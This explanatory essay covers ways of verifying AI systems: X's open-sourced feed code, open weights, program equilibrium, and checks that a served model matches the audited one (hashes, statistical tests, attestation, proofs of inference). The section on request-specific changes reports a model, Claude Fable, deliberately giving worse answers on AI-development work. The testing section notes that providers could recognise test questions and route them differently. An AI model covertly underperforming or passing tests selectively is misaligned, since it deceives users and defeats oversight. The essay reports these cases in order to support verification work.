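The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed several times since March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the 2023 system used models that had learned to rank posts from data on users' past behaviour. The published code therefore did not directly specify how to rank them. Twitter could not publish the models or the data without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not work out why it had recommended a particular post.

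Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was a formula showing how much each kind of response to a post counted, but this was not in the code. Twitter stored those numbers separately because it changed them often, so it had to publish them separately too. The code did reveal that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but this did not show how many more people saw the posts, because reach also depends on how users react.

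In January 2026, Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish within a week all the code that determined which posts X recommended, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The release left out the trained model, its training data and the numbers in the scoring formula. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld the numbers "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said it gave only the pretence of transparency.

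The missing numbers can change the order of posts even when the code stays the same. X's model estimates the chance that a user will respond to a post in various ways, and the formula multiplies each chance by its number and adds the results. Suppose post A has a 20% chance of a repost and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a repost and a 2% chance of a reply. If a reply counts the same as a repost, A scores 0.205 and B scores 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much, the figure Engadget gives for 2023, A scores 0.335 and B scores 0.59.

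The new system was also harder to understand than the old one. In notes on its May 2026 release, X (2026) said it had removed every hand-written feature and most simple rules, leaving nearly all the work to a model based on Grok. Gregor Wiedemann argues in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier code revealed preferences for Musk's posts, whereas any similar preference might now be inside the model. Even the earlier code could be interpreted differently, since Twitter said it used the labels for Musk's posts only to collect statistics.

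In May, X also released a small trained model, which lets people run the whole process but not reproduce what the full-size model would recommend. In August, it added the code behind labels that can limit a post's visibility. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that, according to X, outside researchers had trained and run its scoring system. This is evidence that the code works, but a model trained on different data could rank posts very differently. For this reason, Narayanan judged in 2023 that data matter much more than code.

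The most useful part of the August release may be a tool that shows some users which labels X has applied to their accounts and posts. It doesn't require any code, but it helps answer users' question of whether X is limiting their reach.

Published code can also go out of date quickly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* checked its claims against one fixed version of the code, but it cites Musk's statement that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Outsiders would also need to know whether X was running the published version, which Musk has promised to let third parties check.

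Readers can still use X's releases to find out which information the system takes in and which posts it filters out. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the 2023 code highly redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. Such code doesn't establish that the feed is fair, which is what most people want to know.

### What open weights add

Open weights are much more useful than open code because outsiders can test the model itself without asking permission. METR lists 15 reports on AI models' abilities from March 2023 to September 2026. It worked with developers on 12 of them. The other three, all from 2025, covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen and involved no company.

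The developer of an open-weight model can't veto the report, redact it or choose the testers, so a favourable result is less likely to reflect company pressure. Testers can also control the exact format of inputs, which some of the best tools in AuditBench required, and train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. They can keep an exact copy, so a second team can repeat the tests years later. This would make repeat checks like those in Gujarat much easier.

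Outsiders can also test closed models through a public website or paid access, but the developer can cut them off or change the model between tests. Neither kind of testing gives them access to the developer's staff, internal records or unreleased models. METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen could therefore be more independent than its reviews of Anthropic while revealing much less about how the companies manage risk.

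Publishing weights also carries risks, since malicious users can train away a model's refusals and nobody can recall the copies. A developer might therefore have good reasons to keep a very capable model closed, so doing so is only weak evidence that it has something to hide. Publishing is also only weak evidence of safety. If careful and careless developers publish equally often, publication alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it doesn't help distinguish between them. The findings of outsiders who test the model should do more to change people's minds.

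### Programs that read each other

Open code can be more powerful when computer programs read it. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that acts for it and can read the other programs' code before choosing.

Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a one-off game, each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. But suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

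Two copies of this program will cooperate, and each player gets 3. If a player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can also support many other outcomes, roughly any in which each player does at least as well as it could guarantee for itself.

The basic version is fragile, because one extra space makes the texts differ and the programs defect. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if their texts differ.

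These results assume that readers can learn more about a program's behaviour from its code than AI developers' releases allow. Each program must have access to the other's complete code, that code must fully determine what the program does, and neither player can replace its program after it has been read. Barasz and colleagues' version also needs programs simple enough to prove things about, which rules out today's large models.

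Tennenholtz's exact comparison might still work between two AI agents with the same weights. They could compare short digital fingerprints of their weights without understanding what the weights do. But agents with identical weights can behave very differently if one is instructed to bargain hard and the other to be generous, so the fingerprints would also have to cover the instructions and surrounding software. Each agent would also need proof that the other's fingerprint matched what it was actually running.

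## Checking that the inspected system is the one in use

Audits, track records and published code are evidence about a particular version of a system. If a hospital is using another version, even excellent evidence may not apply to it. Anyone who relies on this evidence therefore needs proof of what is running, as do two agents that compare fingerprints.

Suppose passing the strict audit from the first section raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 90%. If there is a 20% chance that the hospital is getting a different version, about which it knows nothing, the probability that the system it uses is safe is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. Proof that the hospital is getting the audited version would raise this to 90%, but no higher, because a provider can prove a dangerous model's identity as easily as a safe one's.

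### What can change without notice

Kind, a blogger, lists four things a user of a hosted model might want guaranteed: that the model receives the input the user sent, that it runs with the settings the user chose, that it is the model the user requested, and that the user receives its output unaltered.

A developer can change a model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users too much. A provider can also reduce the precision of the weights, for example by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16. This cuts the memory they need by three-quarters but can make the answers worse. The system instructions, filters and tools can also change while the weights stay the same.

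One model name may also cover several versions of the software that runs it. In a video for investors that Willison transcribed, Anthropic says it serves Claude on four families of chips, each with its own software. Identical weights can produce different text on different chips because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. If two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

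Some changes affect only certain requests. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, the model deliberately gave worse answers if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop advanced language models. Nothing in the conversation would have shown users that this was happening. Anthropic had disclosed the mechanism in the system card, and after public protests it began visibly passing such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. An auditor who tested Fable only on medical questions would have been unlikely to discover the mechanism.

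### Evidence of mismatches

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. But the score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, so it wasn't evidence about the version people could download. Meta's announcement did call the tested version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

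Companies that host other developers' models can also serve a model that differs from the original. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao and colleagues checked for this by sending the same prompts to a commercial service and to the original weights, which they ran themselves. They measured how much the two sets of answers differed, then estimated how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

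Sample size matters a lot. Suppose the original model completes a sentence with "blue" in seven out of ten attempts and the commercial service does so in five. Chance could easily explain the difference. If the counts were 70 and 50 out of 100, identical models would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a company's service for one of four Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had served those weights unchanged, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged only one or two on average. Reduced precision or a software error can also change the answers, so the result doesn't show that any company cheated its customers.

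*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One service sold access to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but its answers to mathematics and science questions differed statistically from the official model's in each case. A separate method, which identifies models from their characteristic answers, broadly supported these results. Three services are too few to estimate how common such mismatches are, but a hospital that buys access through a reseller has good reason to check which model it is using.

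### What each remedy establishes

The table lists six remedies, roughly from weakest to strongest for someone who uses a model on the provider's computers.

| Remedy | What it establishes | For whom | Cost | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version names and change logs | What the provider says it is running | Anyone | Very low | The provider's honesty and record-keeping |
| Cryptographic hashes | That two files are identical | Anyone who has the file | Low | That the provider runs that file |
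| Reproducible builds | That a program came from particular source code | Anyone who can build it | Extra engineering work | The build tools, and that the provider runs the program |
| Statistical tests | Whether outputs differ detectably from a reference | Anyone who can query both models | Many queries, repeated regularly | That test questions get the same treatment as others |
| Hardware attestation | That a machine started with particular software | Anyone who knows the expected measurements | Special hardware and set-up | The chip maker and the machine's physical security |
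| Proofs of inference | That a particular model produced a particular reply | Anyone with the model's fingerprint | Many times the original computing | The checking software and the source of the fingerprint |

A version name is a claim by the provider that customers can't verify from the name alone, but a date and a list of changes make the claim more specific. If the provider then swaps the model without changing the name, it has made a false statement, and customers can hold it responsible. Customers also need their own records of which version answered them. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models, turns request logging off by default.

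A change log should also cover changes that affect only some requests. Forethought suggests that developers pledge not to make such changes secretly and publish "system specs", which would describe how the whole system, not just the model, should behave. Outsiders couldn't check whether a company kept the pledge, but employees who saw the company break it would have a clear reason to speak out.

### Hashes and reproducible builds

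A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, and with a good modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An auditor can publish the hash of the weights it examined, and a hospital that downloads the weights can calculate the hash of its copy and compare the two. If LMArena had published the hash of the version of Maverick it tested, anyone who downloaded the model could have seen that it was a different file.

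Hashes are much less useful when the model runs on the provider's computers, because the provider can quote the right hash while running something else. A hash also can't show how much a file has changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system instructions changes the hash as completely as removing a safety rule does.

Reproducible builds let people check whether a program was built from its published source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. If a downloaded program differs from that file, someone has changed it or built it differently. This check could have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor, because the packaged versions contained a script that was not in the public code repository. The check still depends on the build tools, which Thompson showed could be corrupt.

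The method works better for the software around a model than for the model's weights. To reproduce the weights, an outsider would need the training data and have to repeat the training, which can cost many millions of dollars for a leading model. Small rounding differences during training would also have to be eliminated, since they can build up into different weights.

### Statistical tests from outside

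Statistical tests that compare outputs are valuable when outsiders don't trust the provider, because outsiders can run them without its help. Gao and colleagues found that their best tests had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes to models, using an average of ten samples per prompt. If such a test wrongly flags 5% of unaltered models, an unaltered model is about 4.2 times as likely to pass as an altered one (0.95/0.226).

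Passing the test shows only how a service answers the questions in it. A provider could recognise those questions and send them to the right model, or change its answers only on a subject the test leaves out, as Anthropic's mechanism in Fable did. *Real Money, Fake Models* therefore warns against treating a pass as certification that a service is faithful.

The test also needs a reference to compare the system against. For an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can run the original. For a closed model, outsiders can compare a reseller's version with the developer's own service, but this wouldn't show whether the developer had changed the model since the audit. To make that change detectable, auditors could save a large set of answers during the audit and keep some of the questions secret. Later testers could then compare new answers with the saved ones.

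Testing becomes much more sensitive if the provider cooperates. MATS, a research training programme, describes a method, Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal computations along with its answers. A checker then runs the model itself and compares the fingerprints with its own results. With two output tokens (words or word fragments), the method almost perfectly distinguished models with 4-bit weights from unaltered ones. But the checker must be able to run the model, so customers of closed models would need an auditor to do the check.

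### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip reports what software a machine has loaded. As the machine starts, the chip records a hash of each piece of software before that software runs. It then signs the list of hashes with a secret key that ties the signature to genuine hardware. A remote checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

Anthropic published a sketch of such a scheme with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. According to noze, a separate server releases encryption keys only if the measurements match, so a machine with altered software can't unlock what the keys protect. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work as a way to protect model weights and users' data. Google's similar scheme compares machines with "internal reference values". These checks can reassure a company about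 its own machines, but a customer who doesn't know the expected values learns little from them.

Customers could rely on attestation only if the company published the expected hashes and someone inspected the software those hashes identify. That software would also have to check the weights, instructions and filters it loads. Otherwise, a machine could start with approved software and then load an unapproved model.

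The larger weakness is physical access. As noze points out, NVIDIA says in its documentation that the security features on its H100 chip do not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks". This may be acceptable to a developer worried about remote hackers, but it is less reassuring to a government that suspects the developer, because the developer may have the chips in its own building.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

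A proof of inference (running a trained model) can be checked without trusting the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to particular weights without revealing them. For each answer, it produces a proof that those weights turned the input into the output. If it used other weights, it has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes the check.

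The main obstacle has been the time and computing power that proofs require. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues needed up to 25 seconds to prove a computation by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a much faster prototype that its researchers built with collaborators at universities and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-weight model at the centre of the leaderboard dispute.

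On a single H100 chip, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the provider's chip time at 72 to 94 times what widely used software needs without a proof. Few providers would use that much chip time for every answer.

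Random checks could make the extra computing manageable. If a provider had to prove only one answer in 1,000, chosen after it had sent them all, the extra computing would fall to roughly 7% to 9%. If 300 random checks all succeeded, the 3/n rule would put the share of answers from a substitute model at no more than about 1%. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling within each computation instead. The provider commits to a record of the intermediate steps and reveals only a random selection, which cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. This gives weaker assurance than a full proof because the checker sees only some of the steps.

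FlashProve can't yet check ordinary commercial answers. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only on models that use part of their network for each token. It also requires whole-number arithmetic and no randomness in word choice, whereas most services use decimal arithmetic and often choose words partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 answers generated with ordinary arithmetic against FlashProve's version of the model. None matched that version's top-ranked word at every position. A looser setting accepts some deviations, but a pass is then weaker evidence of how the provider produced the text.

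The commitment must also come from someone users trust to say which model it represents. Otherwise, a dishonest reseller could commit to a cheap model, call it a premium one and supply valid proofs. A proof also covers only the tokens selected for checking, so the rest of an answer could come from elsewhere.

The check also depends on the software that performs it. The team wrote a slow checker with mathematically proven security properties and a fast one without them. The two agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match.

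Even if these problems were solved, a valid proof wouldn't show that the system is safe. If Maverick recommended a lethal dose to a patient, FlashProve could still prove that Maverick wrote the answer. The proof also wouldn't cover what happened after an AI agent passed the answer to a tool. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, groups described how they are trying to extend such proofs to other claims, including how much computing power a developer used in training. That would help auditors look for secret training runs, but it wouldn't show whether the resulting model was safe.

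Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services. For now, FlashProve is mainly useful as evidence that proofs are becoming practical for occasional checks on large models.

### When audit conclusions should expire

An audit's conclusion should expire when the conditions it depends on change. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A fixed expiry date alone is a poor substitute, because a developer could replace the model the day after the audit.

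For a hospital's diagnostic assistant, the auditor could list the hash of the weights, their numerical precision, the system instructions, the filters, the tools and the kinds of patients the audit covered. If the provider runs the assistant on several families of chips, the auditor should test it on each one or say which ones the conclusion applies to.

The auditor and the provider could agree on what each kind of change would require, so that a tiny change doesn't cancel the audit. New weights, or a tool that can edit patients' records, would suspend the audit's conclusion until the auditor had reviewed the change. Lower numerical precision or new system instructions would require the provider to rerun a set of tests within days. A spelling correction would only need an entry in the log. The auditor should settle these rules before any change happens, because a provider that wants to protect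 a release has a reason to call almost any change minor.

The provider should report changes to the system, with outside tests and randomly requested proofs as a check on its reports. Each conclusion about the system could have a public status page showing whether it is current, suspended or expired, so that a hospital wouldn't have to interpret hashes itself. If the provider won't supply enough information to tell whether the conditions for a conclusion still hold, the hospital should treat that conclusion as expired.
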